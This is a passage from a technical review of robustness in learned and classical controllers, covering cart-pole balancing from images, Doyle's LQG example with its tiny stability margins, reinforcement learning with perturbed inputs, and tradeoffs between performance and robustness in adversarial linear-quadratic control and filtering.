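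The H-infinity controllers tended either to balance the stick perfectly or to fail at once. In one setting at 0.9 m, half the runs lasted three steps or fewer, while at least a quarter lasted all 500. (The paper's text says that this was with depth images, but its table lists the same average under colour images.)

### How closely the scores follow the bound

Xu and colleagues compare trends but do not calculate the bound for their settings. Their bound for a sampled loop is |pq − 1|/|p − q|, where p and q are now the unstable pole and the zero in discrete time. With their masses, length and time step, the lowest possible peak of |T| is 1.0 at a visible height of 1.0 m, 2.1 at 0.9 m, 2.9 at 0.8 m and 3.9 at 0.7 m.

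These values are too small for sensor noise to explain the failures. The typical error with colour images is about 4 mm, which is still less than 2 cm when amplified 3.9 times, and the cart may move 60 cm. Even with exact measurements, which have no sensor noise to amplify, reinforcement learning fell from 500 steps at 0.8 m to 89 at 0.7 m. The bound increases by only a third between these heights. Because the bound is a lower limit, the trained controllers may have amplified noise far more than they had to, but the study did not measure their |T|.

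Model error is a better explanation for the H-infinity controllers. At each frequency, a loop tolerates a relative model error of up to 1/|T|. At 0.7 m, |T| peaks at 3.9 or more, so the tolerated error at the worst frequency is at most 26%. A linear model that was good enough at 1.0 m can therefore fail at 0.7 m, even with exact measurements.

Another result in the same paper suggests that better controllers existed. Xu and colleagues fitted a model to recordings of the full state, including tilt and speed, from 100 runs. They designed an H-infinity controller from this model and tested it using only the position of the visible point. At 0.7 m, it recovered from initial tilts of up to 6.5 degrees with exact measurements and 6.3 degrees with colour images, more than twice the largest tilt in the main test. A controller based on exact position measurements alone, with its model fitted by a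 different method, recovered from tilts of up to 5.0 degrees.

These tests started with the stick and cart at rest, and Xu and colleagues did not run the main test with these controllers. But the margin is large enough that these controllers would probably have completed many of the runs in which every controller in the table failed. The scores of zero at 0.7 m therefore seem to result from inadequate training for reinforcement learning and a poorly fitted model for H-infinity control. The bound sets a minimum for noise amplification on this plant, but it does not make balancing impossible at any of the four heights.

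The bound also depends on how the stick's mass is distributed in the simulator, but the paper gives only the stick's total mass and length. The formula is for a stick with all its mass at the tip. If the 1 m stick were uniform, its effective length would be 0.67 m, and all four visible points would lie above that height. The plant would then have no right-half-plane zero, and the decline in the scores would need a different explanation.

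The H-infinity controllers reached their final performance with fewer than 20,000 samples, or under seven minutes of operation, while each reinforcement learning policy needed more than 500,000, or nearly three hours. The policies learned more slowly when the visible point was lower or the images were worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that on a difficult plant only near-optimal policies earn noticeably more reward, so early attempts give the algorithm little guidance. They also expect that a slightly richer model, such as a piecewise linear one, would let robust control match reinforcement learning with far less data, but they tested neither idea.

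### Why a difficult plant needs more data

The plant itself may cause part of the slow learning. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* derives a minimum error for any estimate of the policy gradient, which a learning algorithm uses to change the policy's weights.

The proof compares two plants that look alike. The first is x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k), where w is random noise, and its optimal policy is u = K·x. The second has a − ΔK in place of a and b + Δ in place of b. Under the policy u = K·x, both plants follow x(k+1) = (a + bK)·x(k) + w(k), so data from runs close to this policy hardly distinguish them. Their gradients differ, however. At K, the gradient is zero for the first plant and

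2Δ · P · (a + bK) · Γ

for the second, where P measures the future cost of a deviation and Γ is the variance of the state. Any estimate must be wrong by at least half of this amount for one of the two plants. More data help only by making a smaller Δ detectable, and the smallest detectable Δ shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

If |a| is above 1 and the actuator is weak, P becomes very large. For example, with a = 1.2, noise of variance 1, and equal weights on squared state and squared command, reducing b from 1 to 0.1 raises P from 2 to 47. If the learner may use as much control energy as the optimal policy, the minimum error of the gradient increases about 16-fold, which takes about 250 times as much data to offset. (This calculation squares the gain K in the bound, whereas the paper's formula omits the square. With the square, the error still grows without limit as b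 approaches zero, but more slowly.) The result assumes that the state stays about as small during data collection as under the optimal policy. If the learner let the unstable plant drift, the two plants would be easier to tell apart from the data, but few people would allow that on real hardware.

A weak sensor has a similar effect. If the learner's only measurement is c·x plus noise, the error grows without limit as the product c·b approaches zero. Measuring the state in different units doesn't help, because it multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same number.

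The difficulty can also arise with a stable plant. The paper constructs a stable chain of d state variables, in which each variable passes on twice its value to the next, and proves that the minimum error grows as 4^d. Each additional variable then multiplies the data requirement by 16. In simulations of a one-state plant with a = 1, the estimates became noisier as b approached zero, whether the gradient came from a fitted model or from random changes to the policy.

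These theorems match the slow learning that Xu and colleagues observed, since the tilt contributes less to the measured position when the visible point is lower. The match is only an analogy, because the proofs cover linear plants with quadratic costs, while the cart-pole policies were rewarded for every step before failure, and Soft Actor-Critic does not rely on plain gradient estimates from whole runs.

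More recent work shows that the choice of data matters too. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025) compares runs with the same total energy in states and commands. It gives an upper bound on the gradient's variance that is lower for runs that excite all directions of state and command more strongly. The paper concludes that the variance itself always falls as excitation increases, but an upper bound alone cannot prove that.

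Finding a controller that stabilizes an unknown plant can take much less data than finding the optimal one. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2025), in *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability*, prove that the number of samples can depend on the number of unstable poles instead of the number of state variables. Their algorithm applies random commands and uses only the responses that appear after a long enough wait. By then, the stable motions have died out and the unstable ones dominate, so the algorithm can identify the unstable part of the plant separately. It then designs a robust controller for this part and treats everything else as model error.

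This works only if the neglected stable part is small enough for the controller to tolerate. Zhang and colleagues call their condition on its size necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only when the controller must cope with every possible stable part up to that size. A particular plant may violate the condition and still be easy to stabilize. The theorem also excludes plants with motions that neither grow nor decay. The stick on a cart that Xu and colleagues used has such a motion, because nothing in the model pulls the cart back to its starting point, so the theorem does not cover it.

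## Reinforcement learning on Doyle's example of an optimal controller with almost no margin

The stick was hard to balance because of its delay and the position of its sensor. In 1978 John Doyle published an example with neither difficulty, but its optimal controller still tolerates almost no change in the plant. Forty years later, reinforcement learning on the same problem produced a controller with the same weakness.

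### Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

Doyle's example is an LQG problem, with a linear plant and Gaussian noise. The controller minimizes an H2 cost, the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where x is the plant's state, u is the command, and the matrices Q and R weight state deviations against control effort.

The optimal controller has two parts. The first is a Kalman filter, an observer that corrects its state estimate in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The second is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies that estimate by the feedback gain that would be optimal if the sensors measured the whole state exactly. A designer can calculate the two parts separately, and no causal controller, linear or nonlinear, has a lower average cost than their combination.

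With a fully measured state and a single command, the LQR keeps |S| at or below 1 at every frequency. Bode's integral allows this because L then has only one more pole than zeros. The loop stays stable if its gain falls by half or rises without limit, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose full abstract is "There are none," shows that these guarantees disappear when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

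### Doyle's plant and its optimal controller

The plant has two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The disturbance w is white noise of intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The plant's transfer function from command to measurement is 1/(s − 1)², which has a double unstable pole at 1 rad/s.

The optimal feedback is u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates with the same gain d. The two gains are

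f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose that the command acts on the real plant m times as strongly as in the model. The closed loop has four poles, which are the roots of a fourth-order polynomial. Stability requires all its coefficients to be positive, and only the last two depend on m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The second condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1000, both gains are 33.7, so df is 1,135 and a gain increase of 0.09% makes the loop unstable. The first condition, together with the remaining stability condition for a fourth-order polynomial, limits a decrease in gain to about 2.7%.

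The margins shrink as q and σ grow, that is, as the penalty on control effort falls and the assumed disturbance rises. Doyle pointed out that designers had often regarded these changes as ways to make a loop less sensitive. Smaller values of q and σ help only a little. Because f and d are at least 4, the loop always becomes unstable before the gain has risen by 1/16, or 6.25%.

The weakness is at zero frequency, where L equals −df/(1 + df), which is very close to −1, and the sensitivity function S equals 1 + df, or 1,136. The controller therefore multiplies any constant disturbance at the plant's output by that factor, but the LQG problem contains no such disturbance. A constant disturbance w has no lasting effect on the measurement, and a constant command has no lasting effect on x₁ + x₂, the only combination of states in the cost. The cost also assumes that the model is exact. Nothing in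 the problem therefore penalizes a loop that passes so close to −1.

### The plant allows much larger margins

The plant 1/(s − 1)² has no delay and no right-half-plane zero. If the hardware provides a usable bandwidth of 40 rad/s, Bode's integral implies that the peak of S must be at least exp(2π/40) = 1.17. This bound is about a thousandth of the optimal controller's peak.

A simple controller shows that large margins are achievable:

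u = −6500 · s/(s + 40)² · y.

The controller commands about four times the measurement's rate of change, with a filter that weakens its response above 40 rad/s. The loop stays stable while its gain is between 0.49 and 18 times its nominal value. The phase margin is 49 degrees, and the loop tolerates an extra delay of up to 0.23 seconds. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend that a loop around an unstable plant tolerate a halving of its gain and have a phase margin of at least 30 degrees, and this controller meets both criteria.

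With q = σ = 1000, the controller's average cost is 6.8 times the optimum. A more careful design would probably reach similar margins at a lower cost. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when calculating the filter. For q = 1, if the designer assumes that the disturbance enters only where the command does, with an intensity of one million, the system stays stable for gains between 0.52 and 6.05 times the nominal value.

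The plant in Doyle's example therefore allows larger margins than the LQG controller achieves. The example does prove that a designer must choose between larger margins and the lowest average cost, because only the LQG controller reaches that minimum. How much the average cost rises depends on the problem, and for some linear plants theory gives the exact tradeoff curve between average and worst-case cost.

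### The same fragility from reinforcement learning

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Venkataraman and Seiler applied reinforcement learning to Doyle's problem. They converted the plant to discrete time with a step of 0.1 seconds, set q and the disturbance variance to 1,000, and used the negative of the LQG cost as the reward. The policy was a linear system with two state variables and four adjustable numbers, enough to represent the optimal controller exactly. The algorithm started from 30,000 random settings of these numbers, improved each with 100 gradient steps and kept the best result.

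| Controller | Average cost | Stable range of gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The learned policy becomes unstable if the gain rises by 1.1%. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that such a policy could work in simulation but fail on the real plant, or work on one robot but fail on another of the same model. They calculated the reward and its gradient exactly from the plant's equations instead of estimating them from runs, so scarce data cannot explain the fragility. The policy is fragile because training brought it close to the optimum of its cost function. In a problem with Gaussian noise, a neural network trained to the optimum would send the same commands as the LQG controller and have the same margins.

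The policy's cost is about 8% above the optimum, but it tolerates a gain increase roughly 16 times as large as the LQG controller does. Training fell slightly short of the optimum, which happened to make the loop more robust. An experimenter who compared only these two controllers would see a trade-off between performance and robustness, although nobody had tried to make the policy robust.

### Random perturbations at the plant's input

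Training with stronger external disturbances does not prepare a policy for changes in the loop itself. On this plant it reduces the margin further, because a larger σ raises the filter gain d. In the continuous-time version with q = 1000, raising σ from 1,000 to one million shrinks the tolerated gain increase from 0.09% to 0.003%.

Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the command by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. They sampled a new δ for each period of data collection and trained the policy to maximize the average reward over all samples. An unstable loop has an infinite long-run cost, so a policy can have a finite expected cost only if it stabilizes the plant for almost every gain between 1 − b and 1 + b. But training uses a limited number of samples, so in practice it enforces stability only at the gains drawn.

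Venkataraman and Seiler measured robustness with the disk margin, which allows gain and phase to change together. Its symmetric form multiplies the loop by (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), where δ is now any complex number smaller in magnitude than α. For a linear loop, the largest tolerable α is one divided by the peak of |S − ½|, so a high peak of S means a small disk margin. They report the margin as the largest gain factor in the disk, (2 + α)/(2 − α), which was 1.0007 for the LQG controller and 1.009 for the best policy trained without perturbations.

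The experiment used b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 training runs at each level. Both the disk margin and the policies' cost on the unperturbed plant rose as b increased, so a designer can use b to choose how much performance to give up for a larger margin. The experiment does not establish the best possible trade-off, because the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the lowest-cost policy for a given margin. Adversarial training of deep policies has a similar aim but lets an opponent choose the perturbation.

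The second plant is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 rad/s and a lightly damped bending motion at 10 rad/s. The optimal LQG controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of only 1.0091. In 25 training runs without perturbations, the learned policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085 and disk margins between 1.0131 and 1.31. At least one policy therefore reached a margin of 1.31 at a cost at most 18% above the optimum. These policies had one fewer state variable than the optimal controller, so a policy can be fragile even when it cannot represent the optimum. Training with input perturbations again increased both margin and cost.

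Another option is to change the cost. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) notes that policy optimization for the ordinary linear-quadratic cost cannot guarantee robustness, and studies a risk-sensitive cost, which penalizes large deviations more heavily.

### Measuring margins by experiment

Training with perturbations tends to produce a margin but does not measure it. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, measured margins without a model. To find the delay margin, they started a pendulum near upright, fed the policy delayed measurements and checked whether it kept the pendulum up. A longer delay normally makes the loop less stable, so a binary search finds the largest tolerable delay in a few tests. The gain margin can be found the same way, by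 multiplying the command by a factor instead of delaying the measurements.

The plant was a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The policy was linear, with one gain for each of two angles and two angular speeds. Each test lasted five seconds. It counted as stable if the arm stayed within 8 degrees of its target and the pendulum within 4 degrees of vertical during the last second. Turchetta and colleagues required five stable tests at each delay or gain.

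Turchetta and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the most informative settings to try next. One version maximized only the return, while the others optimized for the best combinations of return and either delay margin or lower gain margin. Each version trained five policies in simulation, with 200 trials per policy. They then ran every policy five times on the real pendulum.

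| Training goal | Failures, standard pendulum | Average return, standard pendulum | Failures with 2 g added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | 80% | −0.150 | 100% |
| Return and delay margin | 32% | −0.044 | 84% |
| Return and gain margin | 0% | −0.003 | 0% |

The search for robust policies produced a range of compromises between simulated return and margin. On the real pendulum, however, the policies with larger margins also had higher returns. A tradeoff measured in simulation may therefore not appear on hardware, where errors in the simulator affect a policy tuned only for simulated return.

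Turchetta and colleagues also trained one policy with each method directly on the hardware. With 9 g added to the pendulum, the return-only policy failed every time and the gain-margin policy never failed. With 5 g and artificial noise added, neither policy failed and the return-only policy had the higher average return, −0.259 against −0.366, although they report that the gain-margin policy did better throughout.

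The measured margins are not formally guaranteed. A slow instability can go undetected for five seconds, and longer simulations did show that some policies that had seemed stable were unstable. Testing gain and delay separately can also miss a small change in both that makes the loop unstable.

### Training a network with a guaranteed disk margin

In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) train networks that must satisfy a disk margin. A neural network has no sensitivity function, so they use a definition that covers nonlinear loops. They replace the number δ with an unknown system, possibly nonlinear or changing over time, whose output has less than α² times the energy of its input. A policy has the margin if it stabilizes the plant for every such system.

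The proof separates the loop into a known linear part and a part containing the unknown system and the network's activation functions. Each component in the second part obeys a quadratic inequality. For example, the output of an activation function such as tanh always lies between zero and its input. A solver then looks for a quadratic function of the plant's and network's states that cannot increase under any behaviour these inequalities allow. If it finds one, the policy has the required margin. The policy may still have the margin if the search fails, because the inequalities also allow behaviour that the actual activation functions never produce.

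Training alternates between two steps. First, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights to increase the reward. Then, if the solver cannot certify the new policy, a second optimization moves the weights to nearby values that the solver can certify.

The test plant was a flexible rod on a cart. Junnarkar and colleagues required α = 0.353, which guarantees stability for gain changes between 0.70 and 1.43 and phase changes up to 20 degrees. The reward, at most 4,000, was higher for smaller motion and force. Over three training runs, two kinds of network without a guarantee reached about 3,000, the network with the guarantee about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500.

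The paper attributes this ordering to a typical tradeoff between performance and robustness. However, the gap of 750 between the networks may not all be due to the margin requirement. Some of it may arise because the solver cannot certify every policy that has the margin, and some because training needed a lower learning rate to remain steady. The paper also gives no margins for the unconstrained networks. The comparison with the linear controller is better evidence that a nonlinear policy can help, although gradient training may not have found the best linear controller either.

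Junnarkar and colleagues also certified the margin on a model with a rigid rod but trained the policies on a model in which the rod bends. With the stiffness of steel, the flexible model has a resonance at about 240 rad/s, where it responds about 30 times as strongly as the rigid one. That is far outside the certified range, so the proof does not cover the plant used in training.

### What control benchmarks report

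Few studies of learned controllers report margins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) lists the measures used in eight earlier studies, such as tracking error, overshoot, settling time, average return and success rate. None of the eight entries includes a stability margin.

Their own benchmark compares four deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) with LQI, a version of LQR that removes steady-state error. It covers a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and a small quadrotor. For each plant, it reports tracking error and control activity, including how quickly the command changes, since rapid changes wear out actuators. It also reports gain and delay margins for every plant except the quadrotor, the only one tested on hardware.

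On the two masses, the LQI controller tolerates a gain increase of 21 decibels, a factor of 11, while the learned policies tolerate only 1.4 to 2.9 decibels, or 18% to 39%. But the learned policies tolerate more delay, between 0.25 and 0.52 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for LQI. Which controller appears more robust therefore depends on which margin a study reports.

The reactor has a right-half-plane zero at 2.8 rad/s, which limits how fast any controller can usefully act.

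| Controller | Rise time | Overshoot | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 3.9 s | 0% | 1.70 s |
| DDPG | 2.3 s | 0% | 1.61 s |
| TD3 | 1.7 s | 0.1% | 1.58 s |
| PPO | 0.9 s | 12.6% | 0.90 s |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.6 s | 34.5% | 0.70 s |

The controllers with faster responses had smaller delay margins. This fits the limit that the zero imposes, but one controller per algorithm is too few to establish a frontier. Agyei and colleagues trained all the policies on the quadratic cost that LQI minimizes, so on a linear plant such as the reactor, the learned policies' faster responses are departures from the optimum, apart from the effect of discounting later rewards. The performance tables do not list that cost, so they do not show how far each policy fell short of the optimum.

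The learned policies' gain and delay margins also need caution, because Agyei and colleagues define both through the frequency response of a linear loop, and a neural network has such a response only approximately, for small motions around an equilibrium. The underwater vehicle is also nonlinear, and its margins can change with the size of the manoeuvre. When Agyei and colleagues increased the commanded turn and added actuator limits and unmodelled dynamics, the TD3 policy's reported gain margin fell from 15.85 to 3.15 and its delay margin from 0.32 to 0.11 seconds.

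## Proved tradeoffs in linear control and estimation

For linear plants, theory can establish a frontier, because it supplies the best controller for each compromise between two goals. The unstable plant that illustrated the entropy bounds is simple enough to work out by hand:

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with u(k) = −K·x(k).

Suppose each step costs x² + u². If w is white noise of variance 1, the average cost is (1 + K²)/(1 − (1.2 − K)²). If an adversary chooses w, the most it can add to the total cost per unit of disturbance energy is (1 + K²)/(1 − |1.2 − K|)², which is the square of the H-infinity norm. Raising K from 0.8 to 1.2 increases the average cost from 1.95 to 2.44 and reduces the worst-case value from 4.56 to 2.44.

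The adversary does the most damage with a constant push. At K = 0.8, 40% of each deviation remains at the next step, so the pushes accumulate. At K = 1.2, the controller removes every deviation in one step, but this takes more control effort than is worthwhile against random noise. Between K = 0.79, where the average cost is lowest, and K = 1.2, raising K increases the average cost and lowers the worst-case cost, so no training method can find a gain that minimizes both.

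### Random noise and an adversary together

In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the same conflict for plants with any number of state variables. Their plant is x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k) + δ(k), where w is random noise and δ is the adversary's disturbance. The adversary sees the state and the current noise, and the average power of δ may not exceed ε. The problem reduces to LQR without the adversary and to H-infinity control without the noise.

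To solve it, they first replace the budget with a price, so that the adversary pays γ² per unit of energy. The game then unwinds backwards in time, one step after another, as in LQR. As before, P measures the future cost of a deviation, and it is a matrix when there are several state variables. The adversary raises this future cost to a larger value, M. For the plant above, the solution is

P = 1 + 1.44·M/(1 + M), M = γ²·P/(γ² − P), K = 1.2·M/(1 + M).

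Substituting M into the formula for P gives a Riccati equation, the type that also determines LQR gains. The adversary's best push is P/(γ² − P) times the value the state would otherwise have at the next step, so it always adds to the deviation. When γ is large, M is close to P and K is close to the LQR gain. As γ² falls towards 2.44, M grows without limit and K approaches 1.2. Below 2.44 the equation has no valid solution, which proves that no causal controller, linear or not, has a better worst case.

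For a given budget ε, a binary search finds the penalty at which the adversary uses exactly ε. The table shows the results for the example.

| Adversary's power (noise = 1) | Best gain K | Average cost without adversary | Worst-case squared gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.95 | 4.63 |
| 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.97 | 3.97 |
| 1.9 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 3.15 |
| 14 | 1.09 | 2.22 | 2.76 |
| Unlimited | 1.20 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

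In the example, preparing for an adversary with 8% of the noise's power lowers the worst-case cost by 14% and raises the average cost by less than 1%, because the average cost is nearly flat around its minimum. Lee and colleagues prove that a fixed gain on the measured state is the best response to noise and adversary combined, so a neural network could not lower that cost. They also point out that the robust gain, unlike the LQR gain, depends on the noise level. In the example, it depends only on the ratio of the adversary's power to the noise's power.

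### How controllability affects the cost of robustness

The extra average cost of a gain K has an exact formula. For the example it is

(K − K*)² · (1 + P*)/(1 − (1.2 − K)²),

where K* and P* are the LQR values. For large γ, the robust gain differs from K* by an amount proportional to 1/γ², so the extra cost is proportional to 1/γ⁴. Lee and colleagues derive bounds with the same dependence for general plants. Their upper bound grows as σ²/(γ⁴·ν) and their lower bound as σ²·η²/γ⁴, where σ² is the noise variance and ν and η come from controllability gramians.

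The controllability gramian, BBᵀ + A·BBᵀ·Aᵀ + …, describes how far commands of limited energy can move the state in each direction. Its smallest singular value, ν, corresponds to the direction in which commands move the state least. The quantity η is the largest singular value of a gramian with disturbances as the inputs and the loop under LQR control as the plant. It corresponds to the direction in which disturbances move the state most.

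The proof of the upper bound treats the adversary as a small change to A and B, since its push is proportional to the next state. If commands can move the state easily in every direction, this change hardly affects the future cost of a deviation, and the robust gain stays close to the LQR gain. If one direction is hard to reach, correcting a deviation there has a high control cost, so even a small push matters. A large η means disturbances accumulate in the LQR loop, so the adversary can build up a large deviation with little energy, and the robust controller has to depart further from LQR.

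Changing the actuator's strength b in the example, so that the plant receives b·u instead of u, shows how large the effect is.

| Actuator strength b | Lowest average cost | Worst-case squared gain of that controller | Both costs for the most robust controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 4.63 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 3.81 | 16.0 | 6.76 |

Full robustness adds 4% to the average cost with the strong actuator and 77% with the weak one. The weak actuator also raises the gramian of the LQR loop from 1.04 to 1.61, because weaker control lets disturbances persist longer.

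The bounds predict trends better than amounts. The upper bound contains an unspecified constant and holds only for large γ. In the example with b = 1, it applies only when γ² is above about 8.1. This limits it to gains up to 0.88 and excludes most of the frontier. The lower bound has no unspecified constant, but at γ² = 10 it gives an extra cost of 0.006, while the actual extra cost is 0.016.

A growing upper bound also does not prove that the cost grows. If a stable plant has an extremely weak actuator, both controllers do almost nothing, and the cost of robustness approaches zero even as ν approaches zero. The full lower bound accounts for this by including only the accumulated disturbance that commands can act on. All these bounds are for a fixed γ. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the dependence is similar for a fixed budget ε, but support this only with simulations.

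In one simulation, Lee and colleagues used a plant with two state variables. The command changes the second variable, which changes the first with strength ρ. As they reduced ρ, which makes the plant harder to control, the curve of average cost against cost under attack moved up and widened. The ends of each curve are exact optima. The points between them come from controllers designed for smaller budgets, and the paper does not prove that these are the best possible compromises.

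Another test used a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitching and forward motion. Under pure random noise, the H2 controller had the lowest cost, and the adversarially robust controller's cost was only slightly higher. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly, the robust controller did best, although it was not designed for this disturbance. It also did best against noise plus the worst-case disturbance, as the theorem guarantees.

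### Estimating the state

Lee and colleagues extended the analysis in 2023 to controllers that do not measure the whole state. They proved bounds for predicting the state from noisy measurements, where the Kalman filter is the nominal optimum. The prediction error obeys the same kind of equation as a controlled plant, with the filter's correction in place of the command. The upper bound therefore has the same form, but with an observability gramian in place of the controllability gramian. The observability gramian describes how strongly each direction of the state affects the measurements.

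The bounds cover two special cases: an adversary that disturbs only the state, and a plant with one state variable and one measurement. In the first case, the lower bound is negative when γ is large, so it is informative only against strong adversaries. For the second, the paper compares the bounds with the robust filter's actual extra error for x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) plus disturbances, measured as c·x plus noise, with γ = 4. As c falls, the extra error grows. The lower bound follows it closely, but the upper bound is too high by several orders of magnitude.

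Part of this growth comes from holding γ at 4. Without a sensor, a constant push of 1 moves this plant's prediction error by 10, so no filter could meet γ = 4. As the sensor weakens, the smallest γ that any filter can meet rises toward 4. If γ were above 10, the extra error would eventually vanish as c approached zero, since both filters would ignore the sensor.

Lee and colleagues give conditions for an optimal solution when a controller must both estimate and act, but they don't bound how much robustness degrades performance. The equations for the filter and the adversary depend on each other, and no known numerical method provably solves them, although alternating between them works in practice. In simulations of the two-variable plant, poor controllability and poor observability together made the tradeoff worse than either did alone.

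They also balanced a 1 m stick using a camera that tracks one point on it. In the linear model, lowering that point made the tradeoff more severe. They then tested the controllers on the nonlinear equations with only slight random noise. The adversarially robust controller had a much lower cost than the LQG controller at all three tracking heights (0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 m), even though no adversary was present. The LQG controller is optimal only for the linear, discrete-time model, and the error in that model was enough to make it perform worse than the robust controller, as also happened on the real Furuta pendulum.

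### A filter tuned to its training noise

Al Makdah and colleagues consider a vehicle whose camera may be noisier in use than in training. A learned map turns each image into a position, and the designer estimates the variance of the map's errors from the training data. A filter with a constant gain then combines these positions with a model of the vehicle's motion. The Kalman gain minimizes the filter's mean squared error for the training noise. They define the filter's sensitivity as the rate at which this error grows when the noise changes.

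Their theorem concerns the lowest sensitivity a constant-gain linear filter can have when its error under training conditions is at most δ. This minimum strictly decreases as δ rises from the Kalman filter's error to the error of a filter that ignores the sensor. Among the filters that attain this minimum, the Kalman filter is therefore both the most accurate and the most sensitive. The proof assumes a stable plant, but they explain how to extend it to unstable ones.

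Each optimal robust filter is a Kalman filter that assumes a noisier sensor. Dividing the paper's Riccati equation by its weighting parameter λ gives the ordinary Kalman equation with 1/λ added to the variance of the sensor noise. The table shows the effect for the plant x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + w(k), where w has variance 0.1 and the sensor noise has variance 0.1 in training.

| Noise variance the filter assumes | Gain | Error variance, noise 0.1 | Error variance, noise 2.5 |
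|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Ignores the sensor | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the noise variance rises to 2.5, the filter tuned to the training data does worse than no sensor at all.

Al Makdah and colleagues used the same two noise levels, 0.1 and 2.5, in a simulation of a vehicle that follows a planned path. Their robust filter had λ = 0.307, which amounts to assuming a noise variance of 3.4. The controller tracked the path better with the Kalman filter at the training noise and for small changes, but better with the robust filter after large changes. They also compared six filters using error distributions for clear and rainy weather from CARLA, a driving simulator. These errors were not Gaussian, but the most accurate filter in clear weather still had the largest relative loss in rain. Dividing by the clear-weather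 error makes this result more likely, because an accurate filter has a smaller error to divide by.

The paper calls the tradeoff fundamental and says it "affects a large class of machine learning and data-driven algorithms", but the theorem covers only constant-gain linear filters and changes in the noise covariance. A filter that adjusts its gain can avoid the tradeoff. In the example, the difference between each reading and the filter's prediction has a variance of 0.25 at the training noise and 3.4 at the higher noise. The fixed filters fail because they ignore this change. A filter that monitors the difference would soon detect it and, if the rest of the model is correct, could retune itself to approach the best figure in each column, 0.06 and 0.30.

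More training images from clear weather would not help, since they only improve the estimate of the clear-weather noise. Images from rain would help if the filter can distinguish rain from clear weather. If it has to use one gain for both, there is still a tradeoff between accuracy in clear weather and accuracy in rain.

### Perception errors that depend on the state

The noise in that theorem does not depend on the vehicle's position, but a learned map's errors usually grow with distance from its training data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* assumes that the map's error is at most R₀ at the training points and, within a radius r of them, grows by at most S per unit of distance.

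Let Φ be the largest deviation of the state that perception errors of size 1 can cause, and d the distance from the training data that the vehicle would reach with perfect perception. The distance is then at most d + Φ·(error), and the error is at most R₀ + S·(distance). Combining the two gives

error ≤ (S·d + R₀)/(1 − S·Φ).

The published formula omits the factor S before d, but the proof yields it. The vehicle must also stay within the radius r, which requires Φ ≤ (1 − d/r)/(S + R₀/r). For example, with S = 0.25, R₀ = 0.1 m, d = 0.5 m and r = 2 m, Φ can be at most 2.5. A controller with Φ = 2 keeps the perception error below 0.45 m.

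A better map lowers S and R₀, which relaxes this condition, but the plant still limits how small Φ can be. For the 1 m stick watched at its midpoint with a delay of 0.3 seconds, every linear controller amplifies sensor error at least 15-fold at some frequency. If the error depends on the position of the watched point, the guarantee holds only if the error grows by less than 7 cm per metre of distance from the training data. There is also a tradeoff between a small Φ and accurate tracking, because the plant's equations link the response to perception errors with the response to changes in the path.

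The paper constructs cases in which the guarantee's requirement, S·Φ < 1, is necessary rather than needlessly strict. It proves that if a constant error causes the largest deviation in a loop, some perception error of slope S = 1/Φ leaves that loop without a stable equilibrium at its target. Its example is a double integrator under LQG control. The same happens in the scalar plant at the start of this section. With K = 0.8, Φ is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, so the limit on S is 0.75. If the sensor reads 75% too low, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 while the controller subtracts only 0.2 times its original size, so the deviation never shrinks. With K = 1.2, the limit rises to 0.83, and no linear controller for this plant can guarantee more.

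The condition is necessary for a designer who knows only the slope. A designer who knew that the sensor read 75% too low would multiply its readings by four, so more informative data can remove the problem without changing the plant.

In the paper's experiments, controllers used images of a moving white circle to steer a simulated point, and images from a dashboard camera to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. Over 200 runs for each perception map, the controllers designed with the robustness condition stayed near the training data. Standard LQG and worst-case controllers that treated perception error as ordinary noise drifted away from that data until perception failed.

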